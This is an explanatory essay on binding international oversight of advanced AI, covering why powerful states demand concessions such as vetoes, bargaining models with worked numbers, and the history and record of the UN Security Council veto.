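# Binding international oversight of advanced AI and the concessions that would bring states and developers into it

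## What is binding international oversight of AI, and why is it hard to start?

Under binding international oversight of AI, states give an international organisation some power over the development of the most capable AI systems and accept a legal duty to follow its decisions. No organisation with worldwide reach has such power today. *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, covers forty-nine proposals for new bodies, many of them modelled on the inspection of nuclear material.

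Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable current general-purpose systems and the ones that developers expect to surpass them. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind qualify. A program that only plays chess is excluded, however well it plays, because it isn't general-purpose. Which systems count as advanced changes as the technology improves. This makes a treaty difficult to draft, because a rule that fits this year's models may miss the ones that matter three years later.

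An oversight body is an international organisation with the power to set rules, inspect, or decide whether someone has broken the rules. One example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The G20, a club of large economies, is not an oversight body. Its leaders can announce principles together, but it has no inspectors to check whether anyone follows them.

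A rule is binding when it creates a legal duty, as a speed limit does. Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the government, tests new AI models for dangerous abilities, but it depends on companies to provide them voluntarily. In late September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, relayed reports that the two companies would not give the institute access to new models. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The institute has since published test results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so some access continued, but the companies still decided whether to grant it. Also in September, a coalition of advocacy groups that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) told the US Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups were arguing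 for a federal law, but their point applies equally to promises between states.

After signing a treaty, a state usually has to ratify it, or approve it domestically, before it is legally bound. In the United States, ratification requires the agreement of two-thirds of the senators present. President Clinton signed the treaty banning nuclear test explosions in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. Countries negotiating an AI treaty with the United States therefore need terms that senators, as well as diplomats, will accept.

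Verification is how members check that others keep the rules. IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. No methods this well established exist for AI, where members may need to check a computation inside someone else's data centre.

A concession is anything that negotiators grant to a state or company to make it willing to join or comply. One kind is a veto, which is the power of one member to stop a decision that the others support. On the United Nations Security Council, any one of five states can block sanctions that the other fourteen members support. Many concessions are smaller, such as the ten extra years that the 1987 ozone treaty gave developing countries to meet its limits. A founding bargain is the whole package of rights, duties and exemptions that states exchange when they create a body. In the nuclear case, broadly, most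 states renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology, while five states kept their weapons and promised to negotiate about disarmament.

### Advice, standards, inspection and enforcement

States would have to consent to very different things under "an IPCC for AI", modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, than under "an IAEA for AI", modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. *International AI Institutions* sorts international bodies into seven models and includes inspection in enforcement. Inspection and enforcement are better treated separately here, because a state may let inspectors in and still reject any penalty for what they find.

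Scientific advice requires the least of governments. The IPCC brings together what researchers know about the climate and aims to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". It can do its work without any government agreeing to follow its reports. Evidence is harder to get for AI than for the climate. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who proposed a panel on information technology, pointed out that climate researchers have rich data, while researchers on digital technology often cannot get at theirs. The company that built an unreleased model has the best evidence of what the model can do, so an advisory panel without legal powers may have to rely on whatever companies choose to release.

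Standard-setting can also begin without binding powers. The Codex Alimentarius Commission maintains codes of practice on how to produce, label and keep food safe. It cannot enforce them, but governments across the world recognise them, and world trade law has since given them more weight than the commission could by treating them as a benchmark in disputes over food safety rules. Voluntary standards work well when following them costs little, as with labelling, or opens a market, but less well when compliance would mean a serious loss. A company could easily ignore a recommendation to stop training a model on which it has spent a fortune, so a standard of that kind probably needs the force of law.

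Inspection almost inherently requires binding powers. Some developers invite inspectors in, but those inspectors see only what the developer is willing to show, and the developers most worth inspecting are the least likely to invite them. It also matters who controls what is published. At a parliamentary hearing in November 2026, the British MP Liam Byrne told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that Anthropic had redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe, according to a transcript from Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. A treaty could settle in advance who may inspect, what they may look at and who reads the report.

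Enforcement, which means attaching consequences to a breach, is the most demanding part of oversight. It is distinct from inspection. At the IAEA, for example, inspectors look for violations and the board can declare one, but the power to impose sanctions on a state belongs to the Security Council. Proposals for AI range from trade barriers against countries that fail certification to, at the extreme, military force authorized by the Security Council. These measures require a duty that can be breached, a body with the right to declare a breach, and members willing to act on that finding. Excluding a non-member from a market is a partial exception, since the members need only bind one another.

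### Why look beyond national law?

One reason to want international oversight of advanced AI, beyond each government regulating the developers on its own territory, is that harm crosses borders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes the dangerous capabilities of general-purpose systems as a source of "global externalities", an economist's term for costs that fall on people who had no part in the decision. Cyberattacks are the clearest example. Burnham told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, and that AI tools had apparently enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Investigators had not publicly named the tools, but an attacker can use a model trained in one country against a target in another,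 whose government has little legal control over how the developer trained it.

The other reason is competition. If a state restrains its developers but its rivals don't restrain theirs, it gives up some of its lead and removes only part of the danger. People inside the companies make a similar argument. DW11 (2026), in *DW11's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reported that more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had signed, but no chief executive had. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a blog post supporting the letter, wrote that steering development in this way would take cooperation between companies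 "and ultimately between governments".

How much power an oversight body would need depends on what the competitors want. Suppose two states each think a race carries a serious chance of disaster. Each would rather both held back than both raced, and the worst outcome for each is to hold back while the other races. If each likes mutual restraint best, it only needs to know that the other is holding back, and good inspection might be enough. If each would most like to race while the other holds back, each has a motive to cheat even on a partner who complies, so the agreement needs penalties as well as inspection. It is not obvious which case fits the United States and China, and the two governments may have different preferences.

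The AI Security Institute (2026), which tests AI for the British government, told Burnham in a letter dated 29 November that developers were using AI to develop its successors, and that there was evidence of faster progress as a result. The main warning from its director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, was that, if nothing changed, "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they said they remained highly uncertain. Self (2026) reported in *Burnham* that they saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

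The worry is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without human involvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the day after the letter, describes a feedback loop in which better AI does more research and the research yields better AI. People still set the research priorities and judge the results, and the primer acknowledges that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Burnham went a little further than his advisers when he said the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes those words to the letter, but in the transcript that Byrne published they are the prime minister's own gloss.

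The letter's most important point for the design of oversight is De Zoete and Burnikell's warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may "only become available once it is already under way". Treaties take years to negotiate and ratify, so if the two directors are right, states that wait for proof before they start talking will start too late. In the Prime Minister's Office's statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control over AI systems. He also offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they are free to decline.

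### The case against

Sceptics have serious arguments against binding oversight, and some of the best come from people who favour it. Oversight could delay the benefits of AI. Burnham spoke to the same MPs about huge gains to come in health research and productivity within a decade, and a rule that holds back dangerous systems will also hold back some useful ones, because the same general-purpose model may help both a chemist and a poisoner. International bodies are also slow. *International AI Institutions* notes the risk that a forum with very broad membership takes years to reach a "lowest-common-denominator" agreement, and Ho and colleagues, who themselves proposed a standard-setting organisation, acknowledged that it would struggle to update its standards fast enough. A bad rule does more damage in a worldwide treaty than in one country, because it binds everyone and the members may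 need years to change it.

Another objection is that binding oversight could concentrate power. A body that could halt AI work anywhere would give whoever controlled it an authority that no international organisation has now. Turchin and colleagues, who favoured a control agency under the United Nations, described it as "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI". Burnham asked developers to think about how to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors", which raises the worry of who would choose those actors. Licences and audits can also entrench the companies that are already large enough to afford them. Some international lawyers think new binding oversight is unnecessary because, in their view, human rights law, the laws of war and the rules on state responsibility already cover AI, and governments need only apply them.

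Supporters of oversight can answer some of these objections. Ho and colleagues argue that coordinating national regulation can reduce obstacles to innovation, and one common rulebook may indeed burden a company less than thirty national ones. On power, supporters can reply that a handful of companies and their host governments already control advanced AI. A global agency would still carry dangers, but the choice is between two concentrations of power. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much warning there will be. If dangerous abilities emerge gradually, national regulators can respond as they appear, and waiting does little harm. But waiting could be the most harmful choice if the AI Security Institute's directors are right about how late the evidence may arrive. The directors are themselves uncertain, which leaves room for both views.

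### The starting problem

Even if the supporters of binding oversight are right, they still have to get it started, and the states whose membership matters most are the ones that can do best without it. The United States and China host the developers of the strongest models, so a body without them would oversee very little of what it was meant to. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) makes this point about Britain's hopes for global guardrails, which need both countries' participation. Yet these two have the most to lose from admitting inspectors. They also have the best outside option, meaning what a state can expect if it stays out of an agreement, because each could go on building advanced AI under its own rules. Countries without such developers may have more to gain from oversight, but they can contribute less to it. A state can enforce its laws against a company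 that ignores them, but a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and no higher authority can compel Washington or Beijing to join. Other states must therefore offer them something, and must do so before the body exists, when a powerful state can still walk away and lose little.

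## Why do powerful states ask for more than an equal vote?

A government joins an international body if membership, after allowing for the burden of following its rules, is worth more to it than staying out. An equal vote offers every state the same thing, but states have very different alternatives to joining. A small country that stays out of a trade organisation may lose markets it can't replace, while a very large one keeps much of its trade because other countries still want to sell to it. The same seat is therefore worth less to the large country.

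Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, built a general theory on this kind of reasoning. They assume that governments design institutions to serve their own interests and abandon them if they stop gaining in the long run. From this they drew sixteen conjectures about why institutions differ, three of which concern control. They expect each member's control to shrink as membership grows, because a large body soon stops making decisions if every member can block them. They expect a state that contributes more to demand more say, and the others to grant it to keep that state in. They also expect states to want more power to block decisions when they are unsure about the future.

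Koremenos and colleagues count as contributors not only states that provide money but any state whose behaviour is "vital to the institution's success", and they give the veto on the UN Security Council as an example. A state that hosts leading AI developers would contribute just by putting them under the rules, even if it paid no more into the budget than a small state such as Belgium.

The conjecture about uncertainty also assumes that states are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average. A risk-averse state will give something up for insurance, and a veto is one form of insurance. Weak states want insurance too, though great powers can usually hold out for a stronger kind. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *Insuring the weak* that weak states join organisations dominated by the powerful when they get a free right to leave, and their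 analysis of organisations created between 1945 and 2014 gives this some support.

### What a veto is worth

*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) surveyed the major voting systems and found all of them unsatisfactory, because rules that reduce one of two kinds of cost tend to increase the other. "Decision costs" are the time and effort of getting enough members to agree, and "exploitation costs" fall on members who lose the vote (terms quoted in Forethought's informal research note, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, 2026). For example, raising the required majority from a half to two-thirds makes it harder to outvote a state but also harder to decide anything.

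An example with invented numbers shows how the risk of being outvoted can lead a state to insist on a veto. Suppose full cooperation brings a powerful state a benefit of 10, following the rules is a burden of 4, and staying out is worth 0. Under majority rule, there is a one-in-five chance that the others will pass a decision that does the state 40 units of harm. The expected harm is 8, so membership is worth 10 − 4 − 8 = −2, and the state stays out. A veto removes that risk but also blocks a quarter of the useful decisions, which reduces the benefit to 7.5. Membership is then worth 7.5 − 4 = 3.5, and the state joins.

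Other members may want vetoes as well. If each veto holder independently blocks a quarter of the useful decisions, a benefit of 10 with no vetoes falls to 10 × 0.75ⁿ with n holders.

| Veto holders | Benefit | Net value after compliance costs of 4 | Does the state join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 3.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 3 | 4.2 | 0.2 | Yes, barely |
| 4 | 3.2 | −0.8 | No |

The result in this example depends mostly on the size of the loss from the worst decision. A loss of 40 is four times the whole benefit of cooperation. That would be absurd for a body that sets food labels, but less so for one that could halt a country's AI development. If the worst decision caused a loss of only 10, majority rule would be worth 10 − 4 − 2 = 4, and the state would prefer it to a veto.

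The state's choice also depends on the chance of a bad decision. If the loss is again 40, the state joins under majority rule when that chance is below 15 percent, but prefers majority rule to a veto only when it is below about 6 percent. Between those two figures, the state would join without a veto but would rather have one. Its demand for a veto is then a bargaining position, and the other members will struggle to tell whether it would really refuse to join without one, because it has an incentive to exaggerate its fears.

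Concessions other than a veto would also bring this state in. Extra votes that reduced the chance of a bad decision from one in five to one in twenty would make membership worth 4, slightly more than the veto does. A right to leave quickly enough to limit the loss to 15 would make membership worth 3.

The cut-off at four holders is sensitive to three assumptions. The first is that holders block decisions independently. If they all objected to the same quarter of decisions, a fourth veto would do no further damage, but if each objected to a different quarter, the state would already stay out with three. The second is that the burden of compliance stays at 4 however few decisions the body makes. That is reasonable for admitting inspectors, but if duties fell in proportion to decisions, membership would always be worth something, though less with each added veto. The third is that a state loses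 a quarter of decisions to its own veto. It would seldom veto a decision that helps it, so the loss has to come from elsewhere, such as deals that collapse while it holds out for better terms. If it lost nothing to its own veto, it would tolerate four holders and leave at five.

Another argument for vetoes is that outvoted members may not comply. Most models of voting assume that they will. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* drops that assumption, and unanimity is then the best rule under a wide range of conditions. If a powerful member would ignore a decision, the others may gain little by passing it over that member's objection. But unanimity gives every member a veto, which in a large body could block nearly everything.

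### What staying out is worth

The illustration sets the value of staying out at zero. If it were 4, even a sole veto would not be enough to bring the state in, and the other members would also have to offer money or something else it wanted.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, explains how a good outside option gets a state better terms. In his model, two states prefer either of two deals to no deal, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out, hoping the other will give in, and both go without the benefits of cooperation while they wait. Once they agree, they face a second problem, because each could gain for a while by cheating before the other noticed and retaliated.

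Fearon calls the state that "has less to lose from not cooperating" the more powerful one. A lopsided deal tempts the disadvantaged side to cheat, especially if that side can manage without the deal. A weak state will accept poor terms because its alternative is worse, but a powerful one won't, so the only deals that would last may be those that favour the powerful state. Concessions help persuade that state to sign, and they may also be what keeps it in the agreement five years later.

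Durability has a cost of its own, however. The longer states expect an agreement to last, the more they gain from winning the better version of it, and the longer they hold out. When the states don't settle at once, Fearon's expected delay is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x and y are the yearly values of the two deals to the state that prefers x, c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no agreement, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. As an illustration, take deals worth 0.7 and 0.3 and costs of 0.2 each. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the expected delay is four years. With 5 percent, meaning more patient governments, it is eight.

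Fearon's main case is the early Cold War. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States a bargaining power "which should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out for better terms. Matthew Evangelista, a historian of arms control whom he cites, thinks most American officials preferred the arms race to any agreement they could conceivably have reached. A government holding out on an AI agreement may settle if the offer improves, but one that prefers the race will refuse any agreement that restrains it, whatever concessions are included.

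*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* suggests that bargaining was the bigger obstacle in that case, but Fearon notes that such evidence can mislead, because states don't bargain seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable. The worst enforcement problems may therefore leave no negotiations to study. Drezner (2000) found that enforcement problems undermined economic sanctions that several countries imposed together, as firms evaded the sanctions and governments backslid. Giving states generous voting rights won't make an agreement work if nobody can enforce it.

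Powerful states can also change what other states get if they stay out. Lloyd Gruber's book *Ruling the World* (2000) calls this "go-it-alone power". If a few states can gain by cooperating without the rest, the rest may join because being left out has become worse, even though they would have preferred no arrangement at all. One of his main examples is Mexico, which sought free trade with the United States after Canada had secured its own agreement. In the numbers used above, a state that values membership at −2 will still join if the value of staying out falls to −3. This account is less cheerful than that of Koremenos and colleagues, in which states design institutions to advance their joint interests. On AI, the United States and China have far more of this power than any other country. Together they could create a body that other countries felt obliged to join, but other countries probably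 could not do the same to them without controlling something both need.

### Is it calculation, or just power and habit?

A sceptic could say that this arithmetic hides a simple fact, which is that strong states take what they want and later governments are stuck with the result. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, calls explanations based on rational design "weak and incomplete", though he studies informal bodies, not voting rights. Realists, who put state power at the centre of world politics, go further and treat institutions as little more than instruments of that power.

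Koremenos and colleagues reply that states would not fight so hard over the design of institutions if design made no difference. They point to Japan and Germany, which grew powerful again after 1945 but still could not get permanent seats on the Security Council. This example answers realists well, since they would expect the seats to follow power, but it poorly answers anyone who explains such arrangements by habit, because the old bargain long outlasted the calculations behind it. The World Bank is similar. Its votes follow ownership shares, which were close to members' financial contributions when the bank began, but Forethought quotes a complaint that American influence is now out of proportion to what the United States pays.

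Powerful states do not demand privileges everywhere, which helps separate calculation from raw power as an explanation. The United States has one vote in the UN General Assembly, like every other member, and had only one in the World Health Organization until it left in January 2026. Forethought, using data from the political scientists Blake and Payton, reports that about 45 percent of intergovernmental organisations in the period after the Second World War used majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted voting. Small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity. In the bodies that Forethought looked at individually, the strictest rules usually applied to money, security or changes to the founding treaty. Those decisions could harm a member most, so the pattern fits the worked example. It fits raw power less well, because unanimity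 also protects weak members.

Intelsat, which ran the first international system of communications satellites, is another case the sceptic would struggle to explain. According to Forethought, the United States could have built such a system alone but gave up some control because it wanted the public credit for an international one. Under the interim rules, important decisions needed other members' votes worth 12.5 percent of the total on top of the American votes, or 8.5 percent after sixty days. Nobody could work out the 8.5 percent figure from general principles, and Forethought found many rules that seem to have come from particular negotiations. Calculation explains fairly well why powerful states want protection, but it is worse at predicting which form they get and worse still at explaining why they keep it.

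Posner and Sykes see the root problem as intellectual rather than the fault of great powers, because any group of states would find it hard to design a rule that allows efficient decisions and also protects each member's legitimate interests. They suggest quadratic voting, in which a member buys votes at a price equal to the square of the number it buys, so one vote costs 1 and three cost 9. A state facing a ruinous decision could then outvote several members with little at stake, but could not block everything. They concede that the idea may be too new or unusual for anyone to adopt soon.

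### Depth and membership

Even if concessions bring in every important state, the resulting agreement may require little of them. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They were responding to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept this finding but doubt that it shows deep cooperation. They compare such compliance to a school orchestra that rehearses less and still plays few wrong notes because it has switched to easier pieces.

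A model of a tariff treaty shows why deeper commitments need more enforcement. Two states start with tariffs of 100 percent, and each punishes cheating by suspending cooperation. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to protect a 5 percent cut in tariffs. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Even the threat of permanent suspension can't protect a cut of more than about 37 percent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the finding that deeper cuts need longer punishment is more general.

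Some historical evidence supports this. SALT II, the US-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, was not very restrictive, since it let each side increase its long-range missiles with multiple warheads by 40 percent by 1985. Rules against dumping oil at sea had little success between 1954 and 1978, when tankers discharged at least three times the legal limit. Compliance became almost perfect after governments required special ballast tanks, which inspectors could check, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost to its operator of about $20,000 a day.

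Deeper agreements may not need more vetoes, as world trade law shows. Under the old trade agreement, the GATT, either party to a dispute could block the ruling. When governments took on much deeper commitments in the 1990s and created the World Trade Organization, they gave up that power, and a ruling stood unless every member agreed to reject it. A veto protects a government that cheats as well as one that is wronged, and each government had reason to fear cheating by the others. The rules also limited how far the injured party could retaliate, so losing a case was unlikely to be ruinous. This suggests that a cap on penalties might persuade a powerful state to accept rulings by an AI body that it can't block. But that acceptance may not last. The United States later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 a losing party has been able to stall a ruling by appealing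 to a body that can't hear the case.

Large memberships make deep agreements even harder to reach. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) notes that no outside authority can enforce a treaty between states. Each country may do best by staying out and benefiting from other countries' restraint, so the treaty itself has to make joining and complying worthwhile. In both of his models, Barrett finds that when many countries share the resource, such treaties improve little on what those countries would do anyway.

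A weak treaty can attract universal membership. Suppose a shallow version of the body in the worked example brought a powerful state benefits of 3, imposed a compliance burden of 1, and carried the same one-in-five chance of a bad decision, but with a loss of only 4 if that happened. Membership would be worth 3 − 1 − 0.8 = 1.2 to the state, so it would accept an equal vote. Everyone could join, but the treaty would change little.

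Shallow agreements can still be useful. Downs and colleagues allow that cooperation may begin with commitments that need little enforcement, and they credit changes in technology, prices and ideas with producing more cooperation than enforcement has. They object to assuming that what worked for easy commitments will work for hard ones. One remedy they consider is to admit only states that will rarely need to break the rules, and let those states make deeper commitments. They write "We do not know" about whether governments must choose between solving a problem aggressively and building a wide community of states. Koremenos and colleagues suggest that negotiators can sometimes avoid the choice by adding a second issue to the deal, so that states that lose on one issue gain on the other.

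Barrett is pessimistic about agreements among many states, but an agreement on advanced AI between the United States and China alone could involve deep commitments and cover most of the work that matters. However, these two states also have the best alternatives to an agreement, so the usual remedy of leaving out reluctant states is not available. If they did agree, developers might move to countries outside the agreement, which would give its members a reason to widen it.

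## Why did five states get a veto in the United Nations?

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block decisions of the UN Security Council because in 1945 the great powers refused to join on other terms. The other founders had also seen the League of Nations, set up after the First World War, fail without some of the great powers. The United States never joined the League because its Senate refused to ratify the treaty. The League also required unanimity for most decisions of its Council, which had fifteen members by 1936, so almost any member could stop it from acting. According to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a history by the research organisation Security Council Report, the major powers thought a veto for five states would work better than a veto for everyone and would give those five a stake in the new body's success.

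### From Dumbarton Oaks to Yalta

American, British and Soviet diplomats drafted much of the plan for the United Nations in 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington. All three governments wanted a great-power veto, but they disagreed about whether a great power should be able to vote on a dispute to which it was a party. The British and Americans thought it should not, while the Soviet Union insisted on a vote in every case.

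In September President Roosevelt received the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, in his bedroom to try to settle the matter. Roosevelt argued that American husbands and wives in trouble may state their case but never vote on it, according to *Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State*, by the chief American negotiator, Edward Stettinius. Roosevelt warned that the Senate would resist the Soviet rule, and offered to let the Council decide by simple majority instead of two-thirds if that would help Gromyko at home. Gromyko reported to Moscow, but Stalin's reply of 14 September, which appears in the State Department's *Québec Conference 1944 (OCTAGON)* (1944), still called for unanimity among the four leading powers. When the Americans objected that small nations would never accept this, Gromyko "refused to recognize the validity of that point", according to another entry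 in the *Stettinius Diary*. The conference ended without agreeing on a voting rule.

In December Roosevelt proposed two voting rules. Any party to a dispute would have to abstain when the Council tried to settle it peacefully, but sanctions or force would require the agreement of every permanent member, even one accused of aggression. Pasvolsky's *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the Secretary of State* records that Gromyko told an American official in January that the Soviet position had not changed. But at the Yalta conference in February 1945 Stalin accepted the proposal, which became known as the Yalta formula.

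TIME's *The Yalta Conference's Implications for the Future* observed that Stalin "did not budge an inch" on enforcement. He gave up only a vote on recommendations in his own disputes. In the protocol, reproduced in the National Archives' *Yalta Conference*, Britain and the United States also agreed to support original membership for two Soviet republics, Ukraine and Belarus. That gave Moscow three votes in the General Assembly, where every other state had one.

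### The revolt at San Francisco

Fifty governments met in San Francisco from April to June 1945 to finish the Charter, the UN's founding treaty. Many of the smaller ones disliked the Yalta formula and sent the great powers twenty-two written questions about what it meant. The great powers did not agree among themselves. Gromyko thought a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute. Stettinius, by then secretary of state, replied that Roosevelt had agreed to a veto on enforcement but never to one on discussion, according to the State Department's *U.S.–U.S.S.R. Conversations*. In June, Moscow accepted that the veto would not cover discussion.

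Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, led the opposition. Australia's Department of External Affairs (1945) told its diplomats that the aim was to confine the veto to enforcement and remove it from the peaceful settlement of disputes. In a cable home, *Forde and Evatt to Chifley*, Evatt accepted that the great powers might have to be unanimous before anyone used force, but he could find no satisfactory argument for letting one of them block conciliation between two other countries. The great powers answered that even an inquiry could start a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement, so they needed the veto from the first step. An AI body would also have to decide whether any veto should cover inspection as well as enforcement.

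The conference voted on Australia's amendment during the night of 12 to 13 June. Ten states supported it, twenty opposed it, fifteen abstained and five were absent. Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Chifley*, called this "remarkable evidence of general approval" for his view, which overstated the support. Amendments needed a two-thirds majority, and this one would have fallen short, at 25 votes to 20, even if every abstainer had voted for it. But Belgium, Canada and India abstained although they had declared support for Australia's general position. Evatt had predicted before the vote that "under great pressure most countries will yield".

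The great powers openly pressed the smaller states to accept the veto. Tom Connally, an American delegate who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, told the smaller states that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would have to add, "We tore up the Charter!" He tore up his own copy of the draft to make the point. In a joint statement, the great powers said nobody could expect them to act on a matter as serious as peace and security "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred".

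It is hard to know whether the great powers would have refused to join without the veto. President Truman later wrote that the Senate would have passed no arrangement without it. Yet Roosevelt had warned Gromyko that the Senate would resist a rule letting a great power vote in its own case, and the Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2 even though it allowed this when the Council considered sanctions. The smaller states could not test such warnings without risking the whole organisation. They had more success on other subjects. Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Makin*, counted 38 substantive Australian amendments, 26 of which the conference had either adopted, at least in principle, or made unnecessary through other changes.

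### What the veto covers

Article 27 of the Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Voting System*, gives each Security Council member one vote and requires nine votes for any decision. On everything except procedure, the nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member can block a resolution only by voting against it, not by abstaining or being absent. Decisions needed seven votes until a 1965 amendment enlarged the Council from eleven members to fifteen.

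| Decision | Can one permanent member block it? |
|---|---|
| Procedure, such as changing the agenda or inviting a non-member to speak | No |
| Recommendations for settling a dispute peacefully (Chapter VI of the Charter) | Yes, unless it is a party to the dispute, in which case it must abstain |
| Sanctions or the use of force (Chapter VII) | Yes, even against itself |
| Recommending a new UN member or a secretary-general | Yes |
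| Amending the Charter | Yes, by refusing to ratify |

The great powers also claimed in 1945 that they could veto the decision about whether a question was procedural. This "double veto" would have let them treat almost any question as substantive, but they later agreed informally to avoid it, and nobody has used it since 1959.

The duty to abstain has fared worse. According to Security Council Report, Council members observed it eight times between 1946 and 1951, and one scholar found sixteen breaches between 1952 and 1990. Governments have never agreed on what makes a state a "party to a dispute". Permanent members also have little reason to accuse one another, because each could be accused next.

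Articles 108 and 109 protect the veto from amendment. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the General Assembly must adopt a change and two-thirds of the UN's members must ratify it, including all five permanent members. Under Article 109, two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members can call a conference to review the Charter. No single state can veto that call, but the conference's proposals would need the same ratifications. Australia wanted amendments to pass if two-thirds of the Assembly approved them twice, with three of the five permanent members in favour. Under that rule, no great power could have preserved the veto alone. When other states raised the subject again in 1946, the Australian delegation to the United Nations reported to Canberra that Gromyko had called the unanimity of the five the "backbone" of the UN's existence. Delegates voted 38 to 6 to postpone the discussion.

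### What it bought and what it cost

Defenders of the veto can point out that none of the five powers has left the United Nations. In 1933, by contrast, Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League of Nations after the League's Assembly adopted a report against its occupation of Manchuria. Japan had cast the only vote against the report, but that vote did not count because Japan was a party to the dispute.

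Defenders also argue that the veto keeps the UN from going to war with a great power. The Korean War shows what they fear. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Council because communist China did not hold China's seat. The Council could therefore recommend military help for the South, and by the end of the year American troops under the UN flag were fighting Chinese troops. A Soviet veto would have kept the UN out of that war, but the North might then have conquered the South.

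The voting record shows some of the veto's drawbacks. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), from the handbook and website *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, gives totals up to 7 April 2026.

| State | Vetoes | Of which against new UN members | Of which since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (and Soviet Union) | 156 | 51 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
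| China | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Russia and China each cast another veto in September, and Russia cast one more in October, bringing Russia's total to 158, China's to 23 and the overall total to 323. These figures understate the veto's effect because the threat of a veto often leads other members to weaken or drop a draft resolution. Security Council Report lists Rwanda and Sudan among the cases where such threats prevented meaningful action against atrocities.

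States use the veto when they expect to lose a vote. The United States cast none before 1970, because until then it could usually count on a majority. Decolonisation then brought in many new members that often opposed it, and since its first veto it has cast more than any other state, most often to protect Israel. This fits the idea of a veto as insurance, since the United States demanded the veto in 1945 and did not use it for twenty-five years.

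Critics say the veto now protects the great powers' friends as well as the great powers themselves. *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) reports that since 2000 the United States has vetoed 17 draft resolutions on the Middle East and the Palestinians, and Russia has vetoed 18 on Syria. Some of those drafts called for ceasefires or aid deliveries, which were unlikely to bring great powers to war with each other. In February 2022, Russia also vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine. Fear of a great-power war can justify a veto on military action, and perhaps on sanctions, but not one this broad, so Evatt had the better argument on this point.

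A veto does more damage when it ends something that already works. Blocking a resolution that deplored Russia's invasion may have made little difference to the war, because Russia would probably have ignored it. But on 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft that backed Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara and would have replaced the UN peacekeeping mission there with a political one in 2027. Russia's own draft, which would have extended the mission for a year, then got only three of the nine votes it needed. Russia could say that it had protected the Sahrawi people's claim to a referendum, but the peacekeepers lost their mandate. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reported that the mission would end the next day, after 35 years.

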